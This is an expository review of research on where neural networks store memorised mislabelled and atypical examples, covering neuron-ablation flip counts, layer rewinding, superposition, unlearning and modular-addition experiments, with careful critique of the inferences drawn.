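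None of this shows how many neurons one memorised answer needs. Suppose each answer depends on five neurons out of a thousand, and losing any one of them changes it. Removing a random tenth of the neurons then leaves about 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the answers intact. But accuracy could fall just as fast if each answer depended weakly on hundreds of neurons and had a small margin. The curves also average over the whole training set, so for a network that learned a mixture of true and shuffled labels, they don't show which images it got wrong first. Finding that out requires testing images one at a time.

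### Counting removals for one image

Maini and colleagues did this with ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. They trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels wrong, then took 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images from the training set. For each image they ran a greedy search, repeatedly zeroing the highest-scoring channel (or neuron, in a fully connected layer) and rescoring the rest, until the network no longer predicted the image's training label. They got each prediction by averaging the network's outputs on five noisy versions of the image.

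Each image's count is an average over 30 random training runs, so the result doesn't depend on one network's peculiarities. For a mislabelled image, a flip means the network stops giving the wrong label it was trained on, so a cat labelled "truck" flips even if the network now correctly answers "cat".

The noise is there because image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes chosen to make the network answer wrongly. A search guided by gradients could exploit the same weakness and find removals that flip the answer on one exact image but not on a slightly altered copy.

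The score balances two aims:

score = gradient of (loss on the chosen image − average loss on a random batch of training images)

The gradient is with respect to the channel's weights. The first term favours channels that strongly affect the chosen answer, and the second penalises channels that other answers also depend on. Suppose disturbing channel A would raise the loss on the chosen image by 3 and the average loss on the batch by 2.5, while disturbing channel B would raise them by 1 and 0.1. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.9, so the search removes B, even though removing A would do more to flip the answer.

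The search therefore looks for neurons that are specific to the image. A search that ignored the other images might flip the answer after fewer removals. The gradient also describes only small changes to the weights, whereas the experiment zeroes the whole channel. For both reasons, the smallest set of neurons that flips the answer may be well below the flip count in size.

The flip counts may also depend on the choice of zero as the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their averages did significantly more damage to CIFAR-10 networks than zeroing them, so the flip counts might have been lower with averages.

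Mislabelled images flipped after 5.1 removals on average, compared with 15.7 for clean images. More than 90 percent of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten removals. With 1,000 images in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The low counts could result from storage in a few neurons, but they could also result from smaller margins.

Maini and colleagues also measured the damaged network's accuracy on the rest of the training set. It was about 10 percentage points higher after they had flipped the prediction for a mislabelled image than for a clean one. They take this as a sign that the neurons behind a memorised answer matter less to other images. But the search had removed about three times as many channels for a clean image, which would do more damage even if every channel were equally important. Comparing the two groups after the same number of removals would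 be a fairer test.

### Are wrong labels stored in the last layers?

The removed neurons were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for clean and mislabelled images. This went against a common view, which *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) expresses as "early layers generalize while later layers memorize".

Baldock and colleagues used a measure they call prediction depth. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to those of the image being measured, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. Ordinary images typically have a low prediction depth, while mislabelled and confusing images tend to have a high one. In a network trained with 40 percent random labels, the early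 layers grouped mislabelled images with their original class, and only later layers grouped them with their new class. Test images with a high prediction depth also tended to have smaller margins (a correlation of −0.70).

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) give more direct evidence in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, after shuffling some of the labels. Once the network had memorised the shuffled labels, they replaced only the weights of its last convolutional layer with weights saved earlier in training. The network's accuracy on new images recovered to more than 90 percent of the best it had reached during training.

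Maini and colleagues ran the same kind of test, known as rewinding, on each layer of several networks. They restored one layer's weights from before epoch 30, when the network had learned fewer than 20 percent of the wrong labels, and measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images. If one layer held the wrong labels, rewinding it should have erased them. Rewinding most layers didn't erase them, and rewinding the final layers had little effect. The layers that mattered for wrong labels also mattered for clean images, and they varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.

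Rewinding can mislead because layers learn at different speeds, so an early version of one layer may already be close to its final state. Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining test. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been trained on those images. The information needed for the wrong labels must have been in the other layers.

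If the wrong answers come back, the network didn't need that layer to store them. If they don't come back, the layer may have been essential, or training may have found different weights that suit the clean images equally well but no longer work with what the other layers stored. For example, partway through the retraining of one layer, the MNIST network gave more than 70 percent of the mislabelled digits their wrong labels, but by the end it did so for fewer than 10 percent.

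A third test measured the gradient that each group of images contributed to each layer's weights during training. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data had about as large a total gradient as the other nine tenths, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Maini and colleagues conclude that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones. However, the two gradients add up to the overall gradient, which was much smaller than either. Any two gradients with such a small sum must be nearly equal and opposite, so this result is weaker evidence about memorisation than it looks.

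The two groups' rewinding results conflict, but they come from different networks and datasets, and Stephenson and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 epochs instead of 50. Both results could be correct, since the important layers varied even between the networks that Maini and colleagues tested. Prediction depth doesn't resolve the conflict, because it shows the layer at which the wrong answer becomes visible, not which weights produce it. Early layers could start moving a mislabelled cat's representation towards those of trucks well before the layer where most of its nearest neighbours are trucks.

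Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four language models on 12 text classification tasks with 15 percent wrong labels. In each model, they compared a mislabelled text's activations with the average for its original class and the average for its new one. The activations shifted gradually from the original class's average to the new one's, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six of the 12 layers with layers from a model trained on the correct labels prevented the shift on every task. Replacing the top six prevented it on only a few.

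They also repeated the retraining test, and swapped single layers with those of the correctly trained model. For most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer undid less than 15 percent of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in detail, they had to change seven to ten layers to undo it completely. Both tests are fairly trustworthy, because when Dankers and Titov first tried them on models with memorisation forced into two known layers, the tests almost always identified those layers. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, but late layers mattered more on tasks where the models generalised well. They didn't count neurons, and they studied the mislabelled texts as a group, so a single text could still depend on fewer layers.

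### Using the count to find wrong labels

If mislabelled images flip sooner, a low flip count could help to find labelling errors in a dataset. Maini and colleagues propose flagging every image whose answer flips after fewer removals than a chosen threshold. They used the AUC to measure how well the counts separate mislabelled images from clean ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

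| Measure used to find wrong labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| How late in training the network learns the image | 0.87 |
| Flip count | 0.89 |
| How soon the network forgets the image when training continues without it | 0.93 |

The flip count separated mislabelled from clean images slightly better than learning time did, but less well than forgetting time. Its AUC of 0.89 means that in about one in nine pairs of a mislabelled and a clean image, the clean image flips after fewer removals, so the groups overlap even though their average flip counts differ by a factor of three.

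That overlap matters in practice because clean images usually far outnumber mislabelled ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 100 of them mislabelled, and a threshold flags 90 percent of the mislabelled images and 20 percent of the clean ones. That makes 90 mislabelled images and 180 clean ones, so two out of three flagged images are correctly labelled. Someone would still have to check the 270 flagged images by hand, though that is less work than checking all 1,000.

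The flip count has the advantage of needing only a trained network, whereas the other two measures require following the network through training. But the counts in the main experiment were averages over 30 training runs. If the detector also used these averages, counts from a single network would probably be noisier and separate the groups less well.

### Correctly labelled but atypical images

Maini and colleagues repeated the layer tests on networks trained with the original labels, comparing atypical images (those with low C-scores) with the rest. The atypical images again had about the same total gradient as the typical ones, although there were far fewer of them, and rewinding again suggested that several layers were involved.

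The retraining result was even stronger for atypical images than for mislabelled ones, where two of the layers had seemed to matter. Maini and colleagues could reset any layer and retrain it on typical images alone, and at some point during retraining the network got the atypical images right. They infer that memorisation of atypical images is more spread out. Another reason could be that these images need less memorising. Networks that haven't trained on an image with a C-score of 0.4 still get it right 40 percent of the time, whereas they almost never predict a planted wrong label without training on it. The retrained layer may therefore have learned some of what it needed from the typical images.

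Maini and colleagues report no flip counts for atypical images. The averages of 5.1 and 15.7 come from a comparison with deliberately mislabelled images, so they don't show whether a rare but correctly labelled image also flips after fewer removals.

### Minority groups

Some evidence on correctly labelled images comes from research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to what the label means. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can classify most images correctly from the background, but it has to treat the exceptions, which form the minority groups, differently to get them right.

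You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, zeroed the most important one, two or three channels in a ResNet-50 and measured the effect on each group's training accuracy. When they chose the channels by the size of the gradient for that group, accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 in the majority groups. They also tried choosing the channels with the largest weights, with these results:

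| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Shift in training accuracy with 1, 2, 3 channels zeroed | Shift in test accuracy with 1, 2, 3 channels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 1.00, 0.57, 0.94 | 0.93, 1.51, 1.77 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 47.83% | 35.68% | 4.90, 3.07, 1.63 | 0.89, 2.48, 2.17 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.64% | 56.98% | 3.57, 7.15, 10.72 | 1.25, 0.31, 0.31 |
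| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 0.38, 0.18, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.62, 0.16 |

You et al. conclude that a few critical neurons memorise the minority examples. Their best evidence comes from waterbirds on land, where removing three channels shifted training accuracy by 10.72 points and test accuracy by only 0.31. If the channels held a general rule about such birds, both should have changed substantially. The evidence from landbirds on water is less convincing, because the shift in training accuracy shrank as they removed more channels, and with three removed it was smaller than the shift in test accuracy.

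Another reason for caution is that the network got fewer than half of the landbirds on water right even in training, so it can't have memorised most of them. The gap between training and test accuracy, which roughly equals the average memorisation value, is about 12 points in both minority groups. The groups are also small. The smallest in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, and a shift of 10.72 points in a group of that size is six images.

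The channels with the largest weights are also the same for every group. The results in the table therefore show that the network's answers on minority examples are more sensitive to losing these channels, but not that the channels are used only for those examples. The contrast was weaker on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where zeroing one channel shifted the minority group's training accuracy by 10.24 points and another group's by 4.85.

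You and colleagues measured accuracy over groups of images, so their experiment doesn't give a flip count for any single image. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) counted removals in *FairDropout*, using the search Maini and colleagues designed. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to tell whether a person has blond hair. Only about 1 percent of the training images show blond men, and the network did much worse on new images of blond men than on those it had trained on. They took 100 images from this group and 100 from the others and, for each image, removed channels until the network's answer flipped.

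Predictions for the blond men flipped after considerably fewer removals, though Nanfack and Belilovsky only plot the counts and don't report averages. So mislabelled examples aren't the only ones that flip early. But the task has only two classes, so these counts aren't directly comparable with those from CIFAR-10, where a prediction can flip to any of nine other classes.

They then removed the channels found for each blond man in turn and tested the network on new images. In about three quarters of cases, accuracy rose on the group where the network did worst. This suggests that the channels were reducing accuracy on new images. It also means that the network didn't use them only for the image they were found from, since removing them changed its answers on others.

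### Other architectures

This is the closest to a replication of the original flip counts. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between clean and mislabelled images on another architecture. Maini and colleagues ran their layer tests on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes images with attention, but report flip counts only for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.

This comparison can't be made directly for networks that learn from images without labels, such as those studied in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024). Such a network outputs a list of numbers describing the image instead of choosing a class, so there is no answer to flip. Researchers could add a classifier, but they would need labels for the training images, and the images that are hard for the network to learn may not be the ones that people have mislabelled.

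## Does a low count show that a memorised answer is stored in few neurons?

From average flip counts of 5.1 for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones, Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation is often confined to around five neurons or channels. The conclusion takes three steps:

1. Ablating about five channels changes a memorised answer.
2. So only about five channels support that answer.
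3. So those channels store the memory.

The measurements directly support only the first statement. The second can be false if other neurons push the prediction away from the answer, and the third can be false if a channel passes on a memory stored in other neurons.

### Opposition from the true label

Suppose two cat photographs each have ten supporting neurons, and each neuron adds 1 to the margin. One photograph is correctly labelled "cat", and the opposing contributions total only −0.5. The other is wrongly labelled "truck", and the opposing contributions total −7 because what the network has learned about cats favours "cat" over "truck".

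| Supporters ablated | Margin of the clean image | Margin of the mislabelled image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0 (tie) |
| 4 | 5.5 | −1 (flips) |
| 9 | 0.5 | −6 |
| 10 | −0.5 (flips) | −7 |

Changing the network's prediction takes the removal of ten neurons for the clean image and four for the mislabelled one. Support for both answers is spread equally over ten neurons, so the lower count for the mislabelled image comes entirely from the evidence against its answer.

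Nobody seems to have published this objection, and the numbers in it are invented. The objection applies to real networks only if mislabelled images have smaller margins than clean ones and features of the true class are still active when the network processes a mislabelled image. There is some evidence for both, but it comes from networks other than those in which Maini and colleagues counted removals.

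In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with 20 percent of the labels wrong and on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent wrong, then measured how much each training image's pixels had to change before the network changed its answer. Mislabelled images needed significantly smaller changes than clean images in the same network. This margin is a distance between images rather than a difference between scores, but the two are probably related. Theunissen and colleagues suggest that mislabelled images have small margins because they lie close to correctly labelled images of their original class, which fits the opposition account. However, images replaced with random noise also had small margins, even though noise has no true class to oppose its label, so a small margin doesn't prove opposition.

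Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, show that features of the true classes remain in a network after it memorises wrong labels. They trained image classifiers on partly or fully shuffled labels, then classified new images by comparing one layer's activations with the typical activations for each class, instead of using the networks' own outputs. In nearly every case, at least one layer gave significantly better accuracy than the network itself. The best result for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was more than twice the network's own accuracy. Because these images were new, the test doesn't show what happens inside the network on an image it has memorised.

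In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer language model on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the sums, and read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. On the memorised wrong sums, an intermediate layer gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised wrong one about 10 percent of the time. The next layer almost always gave the wrong digit. The model had therefore often computed the correct answer before it produced the memorised one.

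Together these findings make it likely that opposition lowers the flip counts of mislabelled examples, but they don't show by how much. The wrong label could both face strong opposition and depend on fewer neurons.

### Neurons that other images share

The search may also widen the gap, because Maini and colleagues' score subtracts the harm that disturbing a channel would do to predictions on other training images. A clean cat photograph probably gets much of its support from channels that thousands of other cat photographs also use. Subtracting that harm lowers those channels' scores, so the search selects channels that support the prediction less.

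For example, suppose a clean image and a mislabelled image both have a margin of 5.5, and each has three supporters worth +3 and ten worth +1. The clean image shares its three strong supporters with many other images, while the mislabelled image shares its three with hardly any. For the mislabelled image, the search removes two strong supporters, which takes the margin to −0.5. For the clean image, it skips the strong supporters and has to remove six weak ones to reach −0.5. The flip counts are therefore two for the mislabelled image and six for the clean one, but the smallest flipping set has two neurons in both cases.

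For mislabelled images, the penalty can raise a channel's score instead of lowering it. In Maini and colleagues' networks, the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples pointed in nearly opposite directions, so disturbing a channel that supports "truck" for a mislabelled cat may lower the average loss on other images. Suppose disturbing a channel raises the loss on the chosen image by 1. If it also raises the average loss by 0.5, the score is 0.5, but if it lowers the average loss by 0.5, the score is 1.5. The two parts of the score then identify the same channels for a mislabelled image, but conflict for a clean one. Maini and colleagues caution that their gradient comparison covers whole layers and may not hold for each neuron.

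This criticism also seems to be unpublished, and there are replies to it. Without the penalty, the search could flip an image by wrecking the whole network, and we would learn little about that image from the count. If the penalty affects clean images more, it does so because the neurons that support them are more widely shared, which is a real difference between the two groups. Flipping a mislabelled image also reduced the network's accuracy on the rest of the training set by less.

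Both replies support the claim that the neurons behind a wrong label matter less to other images, but they don't show that there are fewer of them. A hundred neurons could each give a little support to one wrong label and almost none to anything else. The damage may also be smaller just because fewer neurons were removed, which the opposition example predicts.

### Support and storage

Even if only a few neurons support a memorised answer, the network may not store the memory in them. For example, a hundred early neurons might together detect one particular photograph and feed a single late neuron that raises the score for "truck". Ablating the late neuron would flip the answer, so the count would be one, but the information that identifies the photograph would be spread across the hundred early neurons.

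Maini and colleagues' own retraining test suggests that something like this happens. They reset a whole layer and retrained it on only clean images, and the wrong labels usually came back.

A memorised answer can also depend on a neuron being nearly inactive. Du and colleagues describe a neuron in their addition model that is normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorised the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true answer is 7564), the neuron's activation on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. This drop helps the model give the wrong answer. But setting the neuron to zero would change its activation by only 0.18, so a search that ablates with zeros would probably miss it.

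Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, argue more generally against inferring where something is stored from a successful intervention. They repeated an experiment in which researchers had identified 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as where it represents truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each group of heads, random heads often did as well as the original 16. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and found five where editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

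An edit found by training can add new information at almost any location, whereas ablating a channel by zeroing it can only remove what is already there. Wang and Veitch's result is therefore weaker evidence against flip counts than against edits that add information. But it shows that a clear advantage over random locations can disappear when the type of intervention changes.

### Memories as directions

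All these arguments depend on the neuron being a sensible unit for counting memories. A network can also represent something as a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. This allows it to hold more patterns than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with memorised data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained a toy network to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two neurons and then reconstruct the inputs. Nearly all the features were zero in any one input. When the training set was small, the network gave each training example its own direction, and the activations of the two neurons placed the examples at the corners of a regular polygon. With thousands of examples, the network gave directions to five features and largely ignored the rest.

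The researchers measured how much of the available space each example has to itself:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for example i, ĥᵢ is the same list scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. If the activations for every other example are orthogonal to hᵢ, Dᵢ is 1. If the activations of two neurons place T examples at the corners of a regular polygon, Dᵢ is 2/T, so each of five memorised examples has 0.4 of a dimension.

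Ablation gives a strange picture of such a network. Put the five examples at these points, where the two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons:

| Example | Both neurons active | Second neuron zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0) |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0) |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, 0) |

Zeroing the second neuron damages four memories and leaves the first intact, because the network can no longer distinguish example 2 from example 5, or example 3 from example 4. Yet none of those four examples lies along a single neuron. The first does, but only because of how the polygon happens to be rotated.

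Two outside researchers reproduced the general pattern, though in one replication the change from examples to features came at a larger dataset size. One of them also found that a single example repeated five times among 30,000 had its own direction alongside four general features, so a network can represent both examples and features at once. Henighan and colleagues expected their account to be too simple for real networks.

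*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) provides evidence from much larger networks. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for directions among the weights instead of the activations, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. A direction has high curvature if the loss rises more and more steeply as the weights move along it.

Earlier work had linked memorised examples with high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues found that the relation reverses when they average curvature over many examples. Suppose each of 100 memorised examples has a curvature of 50 in a direction of its own and zero in the other examples' directions, while all of them have a curvature of 2 in a shared direction. The average is 0.5 in each example's own direction and 2 in the shared one, so low average curvature indicates directions that matter to only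 a few examples.

To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix, the researchers collected the activations entering it and the gradients on its output side. They found the main patterns in each and paired every activation pattern with every gradient pattern. Each pair defines one direction in weight space, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two patterns' strengths. They kept the directions with the highest curvature and deleted the rest.

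They tested this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10 percent wrong labels, editing the feed-forward blocks of only the first and last layers:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Many predictions returned to the true label, which is further evidence that the network had support for those labels all along. This doesn't prove the opposition account, because deleting a memory stored in five neurons could also lead the network to predict the true label.

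The edit removes thousands of memories at once, so it doesn't show how many neurons any one of them depends on. A direction could also line up with a single neuron, and Merullo and colleagues did not compare their edit with deleting whole neurons in this network. Still, they regard memorisation as hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed. They don't claim to have fully removed the memories, which might resurface with further training.

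Language models don't seem to need whole neurons to memorise, either. In *LACUNA* (2026), researchers trained a model to memorise personal details while allowing only 5 percent of its weights to change for each group of people. In some runs these weights made up complete neurons and attention heads. In others they were scattered at random, so the memory involved a small part of a great many neurons. The model memorised about equally well both ways.

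### Does editing the located neurons remove the memory?

If a few channels store a memory, resetting them should make the network forget it. Research on machine unlearning partly tests this. Researchers try to make a trained network behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, and they judge the result against a network retrained without those examples.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, adapted Maini and colleagues' search to machine unlearning. They took 5,000 training images from two CIFAR-10 classes and, for each image, reset the most critical channels of a ResNet-18 one at a time until its answer changed. Together, the channels found for all the images held about 16 percent of the network's parameters. Starting from the original network, they reset all these channels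 and retrained them, along with the final classifier layer, on the remaining images.

| Channels reset | Accuracy on the 5,000 images, compared with a network retrained without them |
|---|---|
| Found by the adapted search | 13.25 points too high |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 18.60 points too high |
| Found by the researchers' own method, 16% of parameters | 2.86 points too high |

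The search did better than chance, so the channels it found had some relevance to these images. But resetting them did not come close to making the network forget the images, even though the search had changed the network's answer on every one. The paper's own method, which scores all the channels once for a whole batch of images, came within half a point of the retrained network with 30 percent of the parameters.

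This is only indirect evidence about memorised answers. The 5,000 images were ordinary, and a network can classify most ordinary images correctly without training on them. The adapted search also did not penalise damage to the network's predictions on other images. Running the original search on mislabelled images could give a different result.

Newer methods still edit more than a handful of neurons. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) resets neurons that hold up to 30 percent of the parameters. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) questions whether the choice of parameters matters at all. In its experiments on forgetting an entire CIFAR-10 class, editing random parameters worked about as well as editing those with the largest gradients, with an average difference of 0.6 percentage points. This conflicts with the advantage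 over random channels that Torkzadehmahani and colleagues found, but the later study edited individual parameters and measured how much information about the class remained inside the network. Where the edit is made may matter more for forgetting particular images than for forgetting a whole class.

Changing an output is also much easier than removing the information behind it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), researchers retrained only the final classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on the omitted class fell to zero, even though the earlier layers were unchanged. A flip count likewise doesn't show that the information is gone, because the search stops as soon as the output changes.

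### Comparisons that would decide the matter

Three experiments could separate the explanations, and no published study seems to have carried out any of them on mislabelled examples.

One test is to compare clean and mislabelled images that have the same margin in the same network. If contributions add, the size of the smallest flipping set then depends only on how large the strongest contributions are. For example, if the margin is 3 and ten neurons each add 1 to it, the count is four whatever the label is. If mislabelled images still took fewer neurons to flip, their strongest contributions would be larger, which would be evidence of concentration. If the gap disappeared, the original difference would have come from the margins.

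Another test is to run the search with and without the penalty for damaging other images. If dropping the penalty lowered the counts for clean images much more than those for mislabelled ones, part of the gap would come from the search. Restoring unneeded neurons after each flip would also make the counts more accurate.

The third is to look for sustaining sets while leaving the opposition in place. In the opposition example, one supporter is enough to outweigh the −0.5 against the clean image, but the mislabelled image needs eight to outweigh −7. The mislabelled image's support now looks more spread out than the clean image's, the reverse of what the flip counts suggest. If two neurons worth +5 each had supplied all the support for the wrong label, those two would be enough.

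In a real network, the experimenter could keep the opposition from the true class by replacing activations with their averages over correctly labelled images of that class. For a cat labelled "truck", the network would then start from the average activations for cats and presumably answer "cat". The experimenter could restore the photograph's own activations a few at a time until the answer became "truck" again. The number restored would be an upper bound on how many neurons it takes to change the answer from "cat" to "truck".

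## When a network learns a rule and memorises errors, do different neurons do each?

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from a general pattern or from memory, because nobody can write down the rule that makes a picture a cat. Arithmetic avoids this problem because its rules are known. Several research groups have trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. The researchers train a network on some of them, with a share of the answers replaced by random ones, and test it on the rest.

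They can then use accuracy on the test sums to measure how well the network learned the rule. To measure how much it memorised, they check how often it gives the wrong labels for the mislabelled sums, because the rule would give a different answer.

A moderate test score can mislead, though, because a network can get some unseen sums right without learning to add. A network that has memorised 60 + 50 may also get 50 + 60 right, and if half of all sums are in the training set, swapping the numbers could solve about half of the rest. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network on addition and found that its early test accuracy matched what swapping alone would achieve. A test score is good evidence that a network has learned the rule only if it is well above that level.

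On tasks like these, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a network's accuracy on new examples can climb from chance to perfect long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, often helps cause it.

### How neurons add with waves

In a two-layer network for this task, each hidden neuron has three lists of weights: one weight for each possible first number, one for each possible second number, and one for each possible answer. After grokking, each list looks like a wave when plotted, and all three waves have the same frequency. If the neuron squares its input, trigonometry gives

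contribution to answer c = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97) + other terms

up to a constant factor, where a and b are the numbers to add and k is the neuron's frequency. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The other terms depend on where the neuron's waves start, and they mostly cancel when many neurons have different starting points. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters.

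With a single frequency, the right answer has only a tiny lead, because its cosine is 1 and the closest wrong answer's is 0.998. When the cosines for all 48 possible frequencies are added, the total is 48 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. The rule therefore works well only when many neurons contribute.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks from ideal waves with random starting points to estimate how many neurons are needed. The table gives average accuracy for the best type of wave with each activation function. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

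| Hidden neurons | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that square their input | 20% | 62% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| ReLU neurons | 7% | 19% | 44% | 80% | 98% |

A rule that can be written on one line takes about a hundred neurons here, before the network has memorised anything, though a more careful choice of starting points might reduce that number.

### Removing neurons in two orders

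In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on half of the sums. They gave 35 percent of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, a network reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on both its training labels, including the wrong ones, and the test sums.

To find out whether different neurons did the two jobs, the researchers measured how close each neuron's weights were to a single wave. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies. If sₖ is the strength of the component at frequency k, the inverse participation ratio is

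IPR = Σ sₖ⁴ / (Σ sₖ²)²

Suppose there are four components. If their strengths are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the ratio is 16/16 = 1. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 4/16 = 0.25. Strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 84/144, or about 0.58. A neuron's score is the average of the ratios for its three lists of weights.

The scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, in two different orders:

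- **Lowest ratio first.** Accuracy on the mislabelled sums fell steadily, while accuracy on the clean training sums and the test sums stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65 percent, the share of examples with clean labels.
- **Highest ratio first.** Test accuracy fell, while the network kept giving the mislabelled sums their wrong labels. Accuracy on the clean training sums held up for less time than accuracy on the mislabelled ones.

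Each group of neurons can therefore work without the other, which is good evidence that a network can use different neurons to apply the rule and to memorise the errors. The separation isn't complete, though. In the networks trained without weight decay, the low-ratio neurons also help to cancel the unwanted terms that the waves leave behind. This cancelling has little effect on accuracy, which depends only on the highest score, but it does affect the test loss.

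The experiment also bears on why predictions for mislabelled images flip after few neurons are removed. Features of the true class may push against the wrong label. Doshi and colleagues directly observed such a conflict on mislabelled sums, where the network's scores peaked at both the wrong label and the correct answer. With moderate weight decay, the network memorised only some of the errors, and removing high-ratio neurons made it give *more* of the wrong labels. Those neurons, which compute the rule, had been suppressing the wrong labels. The experiment doesn't show how strong this opposition is in an image classifier, where nobody has identified the neurons that compute the rule.

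With stronger weight decay, the low-ratio neurons almost disappeared, and the network then gave the correct answer even to sums that were always mislabelled in training.

### Separating frequencies instead of neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made the task harder by making up to 80 percent of the training labels wrong. They trained ReLU networks to add modulo 113, using half of the 12,769 sums. At 80 percent, the training set had about 1,280 correct labels and 5,110 wrong ones. The networks did badly on new sums, as if they had never learned the rule.

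The researchers then edited every neuron in the same way:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three of its lists of weights.

The edited network got nearly all the test sums right. A second network, built from the deleted parts of the weights, still gave most of the mislabelled sums their wrong labels but did poorly on the test sums.

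This edit keeps every neuron and splits its weights, so it does not identify two separate groups of neurons. The strongest wave in a neuron's weights can help compute the rule while smaller irregularities in the same weights help store errors.

A control by Swaroop makes it unlikely that the edit put the rule into the network, which was a concern because the researchers already knew that the rule uses waves. Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves, taking only the frequency and starting points from the trained neuron. For networks trained with 30 percent wrong labels, this raised test accuracy from 0.4 to 95.8 percent. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 percent, which is no better than guessing, so the useful frequencies and starting points must have come from training.

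They also appear early in training. Swaroop repeated the procedure on networks saved when they first fitted 99 percent of their training labels. With clean labels, these networks got none of the test sums right, but their idealised versions got 85 percent right. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, the idealised versions still got 68 percent right.

A network can learn a rule from data that is mostly wrong because random errors have no pattern in common, so their effects on the weights tend to cancel, while the correct examples all support the same waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, measured this in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and 10 percent wrong labels. Weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, and the few that grew were close to a single wave. The correctly labelled examples drove nearly all of the growth in the 100 neurons closest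 to a single wave.

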